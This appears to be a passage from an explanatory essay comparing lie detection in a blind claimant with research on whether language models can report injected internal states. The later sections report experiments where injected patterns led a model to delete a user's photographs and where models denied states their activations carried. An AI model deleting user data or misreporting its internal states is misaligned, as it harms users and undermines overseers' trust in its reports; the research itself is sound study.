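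The psychologist John Cacioppo tried something similar for the US Army between 2003 and 2006. He explains in *A New Approach to Detecting Deception Using Learning Theory* that the aim was to teach people a response so unusual that it would never occur naturally. Twelve male students read sentences whose last word made them true or false, such as "I support" followed by "terrorism". When a sentence was false for the student, a device warmed one of his index fingers and cooled the other, and when it was true the device did the reverse. The blood vessels in the students' fingers then reacted differently to new true and false sentences, even without temperature changes (p = 0.01).

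That difference between averages was of little use for judging individual sentences. When Cacioppo averaged each student's trials, the method correctly classified the false sentences of 10 students and the true sentences of 9. In later work, most people did not acquire the response. Cacioppo also tried applying pressure to the neck, which affects a reflex that controls blood pressure, but gave it up because people felt they were being strangled and because it carried a small risk of stroke. Even a reliable version of the finger test would not have detected lies. The temperature changed before the student answered, so it indicated that he thought the sentence was false, and someone who honestly said "false" would have shown the same change.

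### Failing to recognise one's own voice

Gur and Sackeim (1979) argue in *Self-deception* that people can deceive themselves, so the man may be neither honest about what he knows nor lying about it. They played recorded voices to 60 students and asked them which voice was their own. People often find their recorded voice strange, and some students failed to recognise it or mistook someone else's voice for theirs. Even when they were wrong, their skin responses tended to match whose voice it really was.

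Gur and Sackeim say that someone deceives himself if he meets four conditions:

1. He holds two contradictory beliefs.
2. He holds them at the same time.
3. He is not aware of one of them.
4. He has a motive for not being aware of it.

Gur and Sackeim took the student's answer as evidence that he believed the voice was a stranger's, and his skin response as evidence that he also believed it was his own. The students seemed unaware of their mistakes, as the third condition requires. To test the fourth, Gur and Sackeim gave another 60 students an experience of success or failure before they listened. Students who had failed missed their own voice more often, as if they wanted to avoid themselves, while those who had succeeded more often claimed other people's voices as their own.

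If this is right, a man might sincerely say he saw nothing while part of him believed otherwise and he had a motive not to notice. He would not be lying to the examiner, but calling him simply mistaken would leave out that motive.

William Douglas and Keith Gibbins objected that self-deception is not needed to explain the experiments. When they used the voices of acquaintances, they got much the same mismatch between what people said and how their skin responded, a finding they restate in *Voice recognition and self-deception* (Gibbins and Douglas, 1985). Few people have a motive for hiding an acquaintance's voice from themselves, so the mismatch is more likely to come from comparing two imperfect measures, as Eriksen had argued about misread syllables.

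Gur and Sackeim could reply that this does not explain the effect of success and failure. Gibbins and Douglas offer other explanations of that evidence too, and signal detection theory suggests a simple one. Students who have just failed may require more evidence before saying "that's me" than students who have just succeeded. They will then miss their own voices more often, while the students who succeeded will claim more voices that are not theirs, even if both groups hear equally well. A change in criterion caused by mood would therefore explain the effect without a hidden belief.

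It is also doubtful that a skin response reveals a belief. A person can be sensitive to something familiar in a voice without having concluded, consciously or unconsciously, whose voice it is. Danesh (2025), in *Inconsistent Beliefs and Electrophysiological Skin Responses*, likewise finds flaws in the method and interpretation of the voice experiments. Those experiments show that skin responses and spoken answers can disagree in people who have no obvious reason to lie, but they don't establish self-deception.

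### How much a response should change her mind

Suppose the examiner's recording passes every check and the man's skin clearly responds to blue. The chance that he is lying depends on how often liars respond, how often honest people respond, and how common lying was to begin with. The examiner therefore can't conclude that he is probably lying just because most liars would respond. Cacioppo warns against this inference, which confuses the chance that a liar will respond with the chance that someone who responds is lying.

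Here is the calculation with invented figures. Before the test, she thinks there is a 50% chance that he detects nothing, a 30% chance that the light registers but he honestly says "no", and a 20% chance that he is denying what he sees. The honest "no" covers registration without awareness, caution about a faint glimmer, and simple mistakes. She also assumes that a man who detects nothing would pass her threshold for a response 5% of the time by luck, an honest man in whom the light registers 30% of the time, and a man in denial 80% of the time. The chance that he is denying what he sees, given a response, is then

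(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.16/0.275 ≈ 0.58

The table gives the other results, which may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| | Detects nothing | Registers, honest "no" | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of a response | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| After a response | 9% | 33% | 58% |
| After no response | 66% | 29% | 6% |

A conditioned autonomic response makes it unlikely that the man's nervous system failed to detect the stimulus. It also nearly triples the probability that he is denying what he perceived, but there is still about a two in five chance that he is honest.

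Even this depends heavily on the assumption that honest people respond much less often than liars. Nobody knows the true rate in patients, and experiments on unaware responding disagree even about healthy volunteers. A cautious man who sees the light faintly might respond as reliably as a liar. If honest people in whom the light registers also respond 80% of the time, a response still lowers the probability of non-detection to 6%. But the probability of an honest "no" rises to 56% and that of denial to 38%, so the odds between them remain 3 to 2, as they were before the test.

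The judgement also depends on the starting probabilities. Suppose the examiner works in a clinic where patients have little to gain, and puts the chance of denial at 2%, non-detection at 68% and an honest "no" at 30%. With the response rates in the table, a response raises the chance of denial to only about 11%. This patient is therefore very probably honest, whereas the same recording made it more likely than not that our claimant was lying.

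She cannot get round this by repeating the test. The 30% may mean that three in ten honest patients respond every time and the other seven never do, and the 80% may mean that eight in ten liars respond every time and the other two never do. If so, more sessions rule out luck but don't help her tell the honest patients who respond from the liars who respond. The probability that he is denying what he sees then stays at 64%, however many times he responds. If he responded in three sessions and she multiplied the rates as if the sessions were independent, she would wrongly put that probability at 93%.

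### When he does not respond

With the figures in the table, a missing response lowers the chance of denial from 20% to 6%. This reduction is justified only if this particular man would probably have responded had he seen the light. He might have seen it and still not responded for many reasons, some of which the examiner can check.

| Why a man who saw the light may show no difference | What the examiner can check |
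|---|---|
| His skin hardly responds to anything, or an electrode is loose | His response to the shock and to a deep breath |
| He never learned the link | Whether he can learn it with tones he admits hearing |
| The response has worn off | The earliest test trials, or a new set after retraining |
| He no longer expects a shock | Whether the shock electrodes are on, and what anyone has told him |
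| He sees the lights but cannot tell their colours apart | His earlier colour-vision tests, or lights in different positions |
| He closed his eyes or looked away | A video of his face |
| He sweats at every light | His response to yellow compared with blank periods |
| He is controlling his breathing or tensing muscles | Recordings of his breathing and movement |

Colour blindness is easy to overlook. An examiner who matches two lights for brightness may remove the only difference a colour-blind man could see. The man would then be unable to tell the lights apart, even though he could see both well.

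Some people also sweat less than others when they expect something unpleasant. Robert Hare (1965) showed people a series of numbers and gave them a shock when the series reached 8. Psychopaths sweated less than other people as the shock approached, and the examiner is measuring the same kind of anticipation. In *Effects of Level of Socialization on Electrodermal Detection of Deception* (1979), Waid, Orne and Wilson had 15 students try to deceive a professional polygraph examiner while 15 others had nothing to hide. Skin responses separated the two groups, but the students who escaped detection were less socialised, meaning they had taken on society's rules less fully. With so few students, the result is tentative. If it holds more generally, a missing response is the weakest evidence of honesty in some of the people an insurer would most like to catch.

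Drugs may be less of a problem than they seem. In experiments during the 1980s, William Iacono and colleagues tested two tranquillisers, a stimulant and a heart drug that dampens the sympathetic nervous system, giving them to people before a concealed information test. None of the drugs hid what people knew any better than a placebo did. But a tranquilliser might affect a learned fear of shock more than it affects recognition, so the examiner should still ask what drugs the person being tested has taken.

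She should also plan, before she sees the data, to check for a reversed difference, which the man might produce by biting his tongue whenever yellow comes on. Her rule for counting hits would treat a reversal as a failure to detect blue, but a consistent reversal is evidence that he registers the difference between the colours.

If the checks go badly, she should change the figures. Suppose he barely responds to tones he admits hearing, so she would expect a response 10% of the time if he were lying and 5% otherwise. If he then doesn't respond, the probabilities are 51% for non-detection, 30% for an honest "no" and 19% for denial, almost the same as when she began.

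### Evidence about honesty

To learn more about whether the man is lying, the examiner needs evidence that honest people and liars would produce at different rates. She might change his incentives by rewarding every correct answer and penalizing false alarms only lightly. The cautious woman from the earlier example would then say "yes" to more lights but also to more blanks. A man who had been hiding good sight could go from never saying "yes" to saying it for 95% of lights and 2% of blanks, which is a d′ of about 3.7.

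If half of all liars would make such a jump, compared with a tenth of honest people in whom the light registers and none in whom it does not, a jump after a skin response would raise the chance of denial from 58% to 90%. These rates are invented too. In practice, few liars would give up a pension for the rewards a laboratory can offer. A written promise that the insurer will not use the session might persuade more of them to do so, provided the insurer keeps it. Some patients with functional blindness might also improve when a reward or reassurance gives them an acceptable way to recover, so even a large jump would not prove that the man had been lying.

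A forced-choice score well below chance would also make denial more likely, although some patients with a functional loss score that way too. If the examiner runs the same conditioning test on simulators, she can measure how often they respond instead of guessing 80%. Their rate may not match a real impostor's, because they have no pension to lose. She would also need to measure how often patients who are very probably honest respond.

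Independent evidence of a motive belongs in her starting figures. If she learns that the man applied for a large payment the day after the accident, she may reasonably raise the 20%, but this doesn't change what his sweating means. She must avoid counting the motive twice, for instance by setting a high starting figure because of the payment and then citing the payment again to confirm the result. Evidence of what he knows is more useful. A message telling a friend that he can see perfectly well bears directly on his honesty, unlike a motive or a skin response.

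Whoever collects this evidence should not know how the man's skin responded, and whoever scores the recording should not know about the evidence. The television programme *60 Minutes* once had three polygraph firms each examine four employees about a camera theft that had not happened. The programme told each examiner that the management suspected a particular employee, naming a different one each time, and each examiner found that employee guilty. If each had picked one of the four at random, the chance of all three picking the suspected employee would have been 1 in 64.

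## Checking what language models say about their own states

A researcher studying a language model can create the state in question, so she knows on every trial whether it was there, whereas the examiner never knows for certain what the blind man saw. She can then ask the model about the state and compare its answer with the state's effects on the model's internal processing and behaviour.

### Activations, injections and probes

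A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them in a series of steps called layers. It uses the last layer's activations for the latest token to calculate how likely each possible next token is.

Many concepts correspond to a pattern in these numbers. To find the pattern for pain, an experimenter runs the model on sentences about pain and on similar sentences about other things, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts the second average from the first. If each list had only three numbers, averaging (2, 5, 1) for pain and (1, 2, 1) for the other sentences, the pattern would be (1, 3, 0). Adding this pattern to the activations while the model reads an ordinary request is called an injection. It would change activations of (4, 1, 2) to (5, 4, 2). Real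 lists contain thousands of numbers, and the experimenter can make the injection stronger by multiplying the pattern by a number greater than one before adding it.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that she trains to recognise such patterns. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0, the score is 1.3 before the injection and 3.0 after it, so a threshold of 2 separates the two.

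| Test on the blind man | Test on a language model |
|---|---|
| Blue light (CS+) | The injected pattern |
| Yellow light (CS−) | A different or random pattern, or no injection |
| Sweating | A probe reading, or a change in the model's choices |
| "I saw nothing" | The model's answer to a question about its state |

The experimenter needs no shocks, because she can read the activations directly.

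### Where the comparison breaks down

Sweating is the man's own response to the light, whereas the experimenter builds the probe, trains it on labelled examples and decides what it should detect. The probe can detect information that has no influence on what the model does, just as a camera pointed at the man's retina could show that an image of the light had formed there even if nothing further along in his brain used it. A change in the model's choices is closer to sweating, because the model produces it.

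The comparison is weakest at the last step of the inference, from perceiving to lying. Someone who lies says something they believe is false in order to mislead. Developers train many models to deny having feelings, and such a model might answer "no" without any belief about its state or any aim in answering, in which case a false answer would not be a lie.

"Injected pain" refers only to a pattern that researchers took from sentences about pain. The experiments test whether models can report the pattern, not whether they feel anything.

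### Models that notice an injection

Some models do notice injections. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told versions of Anthropic's Claude that researchers might inject a "thought", then asked whether the models detected one and what it was about. The injected patterns stood for 50 randomly chosen words. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a detection before mentioning the word, and then named the right concept.

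Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so its actual rate of false alarms is probably below 3%. The success rate is low, but a model that reports an injected thought before writing anything about the concept can't have inferred the injection from its own text.

An injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same patterns during unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Ely Hahami and colleagues (2025) did find this bias in a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. The wording of the question also matters. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested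 that the model had noticed the concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it in the next turn, the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations preceding the word, the model described the word as intentional. Its account of what it had meant to say therefore depended partly on its earlier activations.

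Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes, and does so without that influence running through the model's own written words. The model must also register that it is in the state, rather than merely producing the word for it. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet this last requirement. Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel (2026) found that models which detect injections cannot reliably distinguish them from matched changes to the input text, so these models may notice only that something is odd.

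Even Opus 4.1 failed to detect the injected pattern on most trials. When Lindsey injected the pattern for "ocean", the model once answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." This is the closest equivalent to the man who sweats at the blue light and says he saw nothing, because the pattern affected the model's words while the model denied detecting it.

### Injected pain

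*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) tested such denials more thoroughly. Ferrara used a pattern for pain from Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg (2026), who had found that injecting it makes models more willing to delete a user's photographs. He tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B (the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of adjustable numbers). He also tested both Qwen models with an adapter (a small set of extra trained weights) that Tagliabue and colleagues had made to stop the models from denying feelings.

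Each model did 120 neutral tasks while Ferrara injected pain, sadness, fear or a random pattern at one of four strengths. He then asked whether anything had changed, and offered five answers: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, or nothing. He worded the question in three ways, including "how do you feel right now?"

He did sham runs, in which he injected nothing, to count false alarms. He also scaled the random patterns so that they disturbed the model's choice of words as much as the pain pattern did. A model that detected only the disturbance would then respond equally to both kinds of pattern.

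The model's own text could also reveal the injection, just as a blind man could learn that a lamp had come on by hearing it click. Llama wrote about guilt and worthlessness under injected pain, and a model can read what it has written. Ferrara therefore gave the model the same transcript without any injection and asked the same question. The model's answers are evidence that it has access to its state only if they are correct more often than in this text-only condition.

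Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of the 2,880 trials with injected pain, half of which used the adapter. Without the adapter, it answered every question by saying that nothing had changed. In 35 of the 36 combinations of model, wording and strength, the smaller models never named pain either. In the remaining combination, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 from the text alone.

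A probe could tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with only 58% to 77% for probes on the text-only transcripts. The probe read the last token before the answer, where Ferrara had injected nothing, so the model had carried the information forward from earlier tokens. This accuracy therefore shows more than that he had succeeded in adding the pattern.

The injection also changed what the models did. Ferrara offered Qwen2.5-32B one button that deletes the user's photographs and another that turns on a desk lamp.

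| Injected pattern | Chose to delete the photographs |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Pain | 80% |
| Sadness | 29% |
| Fear | 3% |
| Random | 23% |

Most of this effect is specific to pain, since the other patterns produced much less of it. But when he replaced the lamp with a switch connected to nothing, pain and sadness each led the model to delete the photographs in 56% of trials.

In a related task, the harmful button was described as relieving pain. With injected pain, the model chose to delete the user's files in 67% of trials when this button was described first and in 9% when it was described second, so part of the effect was a preference for whichever button came first. Ferrara asked about the model's state after each choice, and the model never named pain, even after 373 harmful choices.

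He had switched the injection off by the time the models wrote most of their reports, which might explain the denials. He therefore repeated the test with the injection still on during the question and the answer. At about the strength that Tagliabue and colleagues had used, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 38% of reports about itself, but it also found pain in 38% of neutral passages by someone else. The injection was affecting all its judgements about emotion, much as a frightened man may sweat at every light. The results were better for sadness and fear, which models named more often in themselves than in the neutral passage in 6 of 20 comparisons.

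"Pain" may also be the wrong word for the pattern. When Ferrara had Llama complete sentences ending in "I feel:", the pattern never produced words for physical pain, but at the usual strength 9 of 10 completions contained words such as "guilty" or "stupid". Rejecting "pain" as a description might therefore be reasonable for a model in this condition, but Qwen2.5-32B answered every time that nothing had changed, which is less reasonable.

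### What the trained adapter shows

Ferrara then trained a different adapter to report the injected state. In both training and testing, the transcript was worded the same whichever state he injected, so the models could get the answer only from their activations. After training on 80 tasks, the adapted models correctly named pain, sadness and fear on all 40 remaining tasks, while the same models without the adapter never named them correctly.

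This shows that neither the question nor the scoring made a correct report impossible, and that the information reaches a place from which a model can learn to use it in an answer. But the untrained model may have had no way to use it. The adapter changes how the model moves information between tokens, and Ferrara acknowledges that training may have created a route to the answer rather than opened an existing one. Similarly, if a deaf woman hears a tone after getting a cochlear implant, it doesn't follow that she heard tones before and denied it.

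To test how general the new ability was, he trained an adapter on pain, fear, joy, the ocean, bread and one random pattern, then tested it on five patterns that were not in its training. Qwen2.5-7B identified the trained patterns every time, but the new ones in only 0% to 6% of trials. It labelled sadness "pain" every time, because pain was the most similar pattern it had been trained on. Llama identified none of the new patterns. The adapters seem to have learned labels for particular patterns more than a general ability to report states.

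However, training rewarded only the six labels it used, so an adapter may have recognised a new state but avoided naming it. When Ferrara asked Qwen how it felt, a wording he had not used in training, it correctly named anger, a state new to it, in 51% of trials.

### A signal that fades before the answer

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B can detect injected concepts but denies the injections by default. They injected one of nine concepts, such as bread or death, while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation. They had written this exchange in advance, so the injection could not change its words. They then removed the injection and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

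The model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added the summary of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states. The probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

Treating these averages as false alarm and hit rates gives a d′ of about 0.13 without the document and 2.15 with it. If the document had only lowered the model's threshold for answering "yes", d′ would have stayed the same. But a model that nearly always answers "no", like the man who says "no" to every light, will have a d′ near zero whatever information it has, so the low value without the document doesn't mean that the model was insensitive to injections.

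Pearson-Vogel and colleagues looked for that information with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to earlier layers to show what it would answer if it stopped there. They had injected the concepts into layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64. Trials with and without an injection began to differ at about layer 48. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

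The logit lens is also the experimenter's instrument, and the last layers are part of how the model works out its answer, so the lens readings don't establish that the model knew the answer and suppressed it at the last moment. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that later training may discourage models from making unusual claims about themselves, that such claims may be rare in the text models learn from, or that the model may answer "no" by default when a question is unfamiliar. They did not test any of these explanations.

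They tested whether injections make "yes" more likely for any question. With plain factual questions, the probability of "yes" hardly changed. With questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it rose by up to 25.8 percentage points, compared with up to 39.1 for the question about injected thoughts. Some of the increase on the injected-thoughts question may therefore come from injections making the model less certain.

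A document also helped when its content was irrelevant. When asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", the model was right 68% of the time without a document and 84% after a page of meaningless Latin. These figures average its accuracy on trials with and without an injection. This question is easier than the one about injected thoughts, because a concept could stand out without the model noticing that anyone had injected it.

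In a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document had the opposite effect. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because the model now said "yes" 97% of the time when there was no injection. For the average to be 37.9%, it must have said "yes" only about 73% of the time when there was one. Its answers still depended on the injection, but in the wrong direction. If a person scored this far below chance, an examiner might suspect them of giving wrong answers on purpose. For the model, a simpler explanation is that the document persuaded it to claim a detection and the injection interfered with that claim.

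### Missing access or trained denial

When a model falsely says "no" about one of its own states, information about that state may never reach whatever produces the answer. This missing access would resemble non-detection or registration without awareness in a person. Alternatively, the information may reach it, but a habit of saying "no" that the model learned in training may override it. This trained denial is closer to a very strict criterion for saying "yes" than to lying, since a habit needs no intention to deceive.

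Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma3-27B arrives at its answer. They analysed features, which are recurring patterns that a separate program picks out of the activations. Some features, called gates, push the answer towards "No" and are most active when there has been no injection. An injection activates many other features, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates, allowing the model to answer "Yes".

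When Macar and colleagues reset the gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. But when they started the model's reply with a statement that it detected an injected thought and let it complete the sentence, it named the right concept in 46% of trials, compared with 58% before the reset. The model could therefore answer "No" while it still had information about the concept, as trained denial predicts.

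But training did more than hide an ability the model already had. The version of Gemma that had only learned to predict text said "yes" about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, accurate detection first appeared after developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, the same stage that produced the default "No".

Training models to refuse some requests may also teach them to deny having inner states. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection of injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In signal detection terms, this could be entirely a change of criterion. If the original false alarm rate was really 0.1%, d′ was about 1.85 before the change and 1.81 after it. The model would then have been about as sensitive to injections before the change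 as after it, but much less likely to report them.

Ferrara's results with the adapter that stops denials of feelings look more like a lack of access than like denial. When he asked about injected patterns, Qwen2.5-7B with this adapter reported "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90% to 96% of trials. It did so even when he had injected nothing, and it never named pain. The adapter changed the model's default answer without making it more accurate. But the adapter may have left other habits of denial in place, and it was not designed to help the model detect injections.

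Training to report also gave different results in the two laboratories. Macar and colleagues used 400 concepts to train a single pattern, which they added to Gemma's activations on every trial. On 100 concepts not used in training, the model's detection rate rose by 75 percentage points, with no false alarms. This suggests that training drew on a general ability the model already had. Ferrara's adapters hardly generalised, but they had learned only six patterns, in smaller models, so the two results do not contradict each other.

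### Deception features and claims of consciousness

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) argue that models may be playing a role when they deny having experiences. They told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious at that moment. While it answered, they weakened or strengthened features that seem to represent deception and roleplay. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of trials when they weakened these features and in 16% when they strengthened them.

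Berg and colleagues made the same changes while the model answered 817 factual questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. It answered 44% of them truthfully with the features weakened and 20% with the features strengthened. They take this as evidence that the features affect honesty in general. If so, the claims of consciousness would be the more honest answers.

Some commentators regard such claims as roleplay to please the user. Berg and colleagues reply that, if so, strengthening roleplay should have produced more of them. But if the model is playing the helpful assistant that its developers trained to deny consciousness, strengthening roleplay should produce more denials, as it did. The results on factual questions don't settle the matter either, because strengthening the features may have made the model worse at answering, regardless of what those features represent.

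Weakening the features may instead remove a trained ban on claiming consciousness. Berg and colleagues point out that the same changes produced no such claims after other prompts, and had little effect on whether the model wrote violent or sexual text. They accept that these results do not fully rule this out, and that a model could imitate how people describe their experiences without any roleplay feature becoming active.

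A more basic problem is that nobody knows whether the models are conscious. Researchers know whether they injected a pattern, so they can count a "yes" as a hit or a false alarm. They cannot score a claim to be conscious this way, so a change from 16% to 96% shows that the features affect the answer but not which answer is true.

### Questions that disturb the state

Asking a model about its state may also change that state, and the model may then correctly describe the changed state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) examined eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters in 100 conversations each. They trained probes to estimate from a model's activations how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it appeared. After each reply, they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9 on one of these qualities, and read the probe before the question and again just as the model began to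 answer.

To measure the question's effect, the researchers compared this second reading with one taken at the same point after an ordinary message. The question shifted the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much, so mentioning feelings did not cause the shift. The models' ratings matched the probe reading taken after the question much more closely than the one taken before it. Where ratings and readings were clearly related, the later reading explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings and the earlier one explained 2.0%.

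The ratings depended on the states in some way. When Martorell and Bianchi injected the pattern for a quality, the average rating changed by 0.9 to 2.1 points in the expected direction. But a rating was most strongly related to the probe for the same quality in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and quality. A model's rating of its happiness could therefore reflect its interest as much as its happiness.

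Ferrara's results are unlikely to be due to the question disturbing the injected state. His probes could still identify that state at the start of the answer, and the models rarely named pain even when he kept the injection on throughout. Such disturbance is a bigger problem for anyone who asks a model about a state that arose naturally during a conversation.

### Tracing a report to its cause

A model's report about its own state can be accurate without being caused by that state. For example, a model that says it prefers quiet washing machines may be right, even if it says so only because most people prefer them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call a report grounded if it comes from the process it describes. They tried to detect grounding without relying on the report's content.

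Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 invented characters. Each character had random weights for five attributes, such as price and noise, so the model could not infer them from common sense. The training data included only which product each character chose. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the weights.

After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices fitted the hidden weights well (correlation 0.82), but the weights it stated correlated only 0.25 with those its choices implied. By step 3,000 this second correlation had risen to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences. The information about preferences had also moved five or six layers earlier in the model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that it had previously been stored too late to reach the parts of the model that put information into words.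 The early mismatch looks like a lack of access rather than denial, since developers have no obvious reason to train a model to deny an invented character's preferences about washing machines.

They then built 32 pairs of models and trained each pair on a new character. One model in each pair reported its preferences accurately and the other did not. For each model, they estimated which parts mattered for its choices and which mattered for its reports. The two sets had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 is a perfect match. But they built all the accurate models on the version from step 3,000 and all the inaccurate ones on the version from step 1,000, so some other difference between these versions could have produced the result.

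In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a more exact task. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled words, or nowhere, and the model had to give that word's label or answer "none". The text was the same in every case. Only the first token of the answer counted, so the model could not learn anything from its own writing.

| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
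|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. These rates apply to concepts that the models had located well in earlier trials, so they would probably be lower for concepts chosen at random. Llama-3.1-8B is also one of the models that hardly ever named injected pain, so a model can give useful answers about where an injection is even when its answers about what was injected are useless.

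Zou and colleagues traced the answers to attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one token to another. A small group called the gate heads affects whether the model reports any position, and one or two others, the router heads, help select the position. When the researchers reset the gate heads to the values they have without an injection, the models often answered "none" even though the router heads still carried information about the position. A model can therefore carry information about the right position and fail to report it. Because the researchers caused these failures, the results do not show how many ordinary failures arise this way.

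### Results that would favour each explanation

No single experiment is likely to separate missing access from trained denial in every model, because a model may have access to some of its states and not to others. Several results would help separate the two for any given state.

| What the experimenter does | Favours missing access | Favours trained denial |
|---|---|---|
| Weakens the default "No" | "Yes" becomes more common whether or not there was an injection | "Yes" becomes common mainly after injections, and the model names the right state |
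| Removes "nothing" from the possible answers | The model does no better than from its text alone | The model picks the right state more often than from its text alone |
| Trains the model to report some states | It cannot report new ones | It can report new ones too |
| Tests earlier versions of the model | They cannot report the state either | They report it correctly, and later training stops them |

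Ferrara removed "nothing" from the answer options for the three smaller configurations and asked, for instance, whether an injected pattern was closer to pain or to sadness. When he injected pain or sadness at the usual layer, no model chose the right label significantly more often than it did from the text alone. When he injected sadness at an earlier layer, Llama chose "sadness" over "fear" in 18 more trials in a hundred, perhaps because the pattern at that layer still carries the word it came from. Injecting pain there did not make either of the models he tested choose "pain" more often. These results therefore favour missing access as the explanation for pain, but less clearly for sadness.

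However, in the 162 comparisons he made across all the patterns injected at the usual layer, the injection moved choices away from the right label in 20 and towards it in 6. Chance alone should produce about four of each. When he injected pain into Qwen2.5-7B with the adapter that stops denials, the model chose "pain" over "fear" 46% of the time, compared with 59% from the text alone.

Like a man's below-chance score, this shift means the hidden state affects the answer. But the injection could affect the answer by making the word "fear" more likely, without the model identifying the state as pain. To find out more, Ferrara proposes recording the change in activations that an injection causes and copying it into a run without an injection, at the point where the answer forms. The untrained model would probably lack a route from the state to the answer if it still didn't name the state, even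 with its default "No" weakened, while a model trained to report the state did.

Evidence for trained denial would not show that a model was lying. The experimenter would need evidence that the model represents the state as its own and answers "no" in order to achieve something. She might check whether it reports the state when nothing depends on the answer but denies it when a denial brings a reward. Macar and colleagues varied the reward in one of their prompts, but they did so to test whether the model was falsely claiming detections as an excuse to talk about the injected concept. A test for lying to conceal a state would have to reward a false "no".
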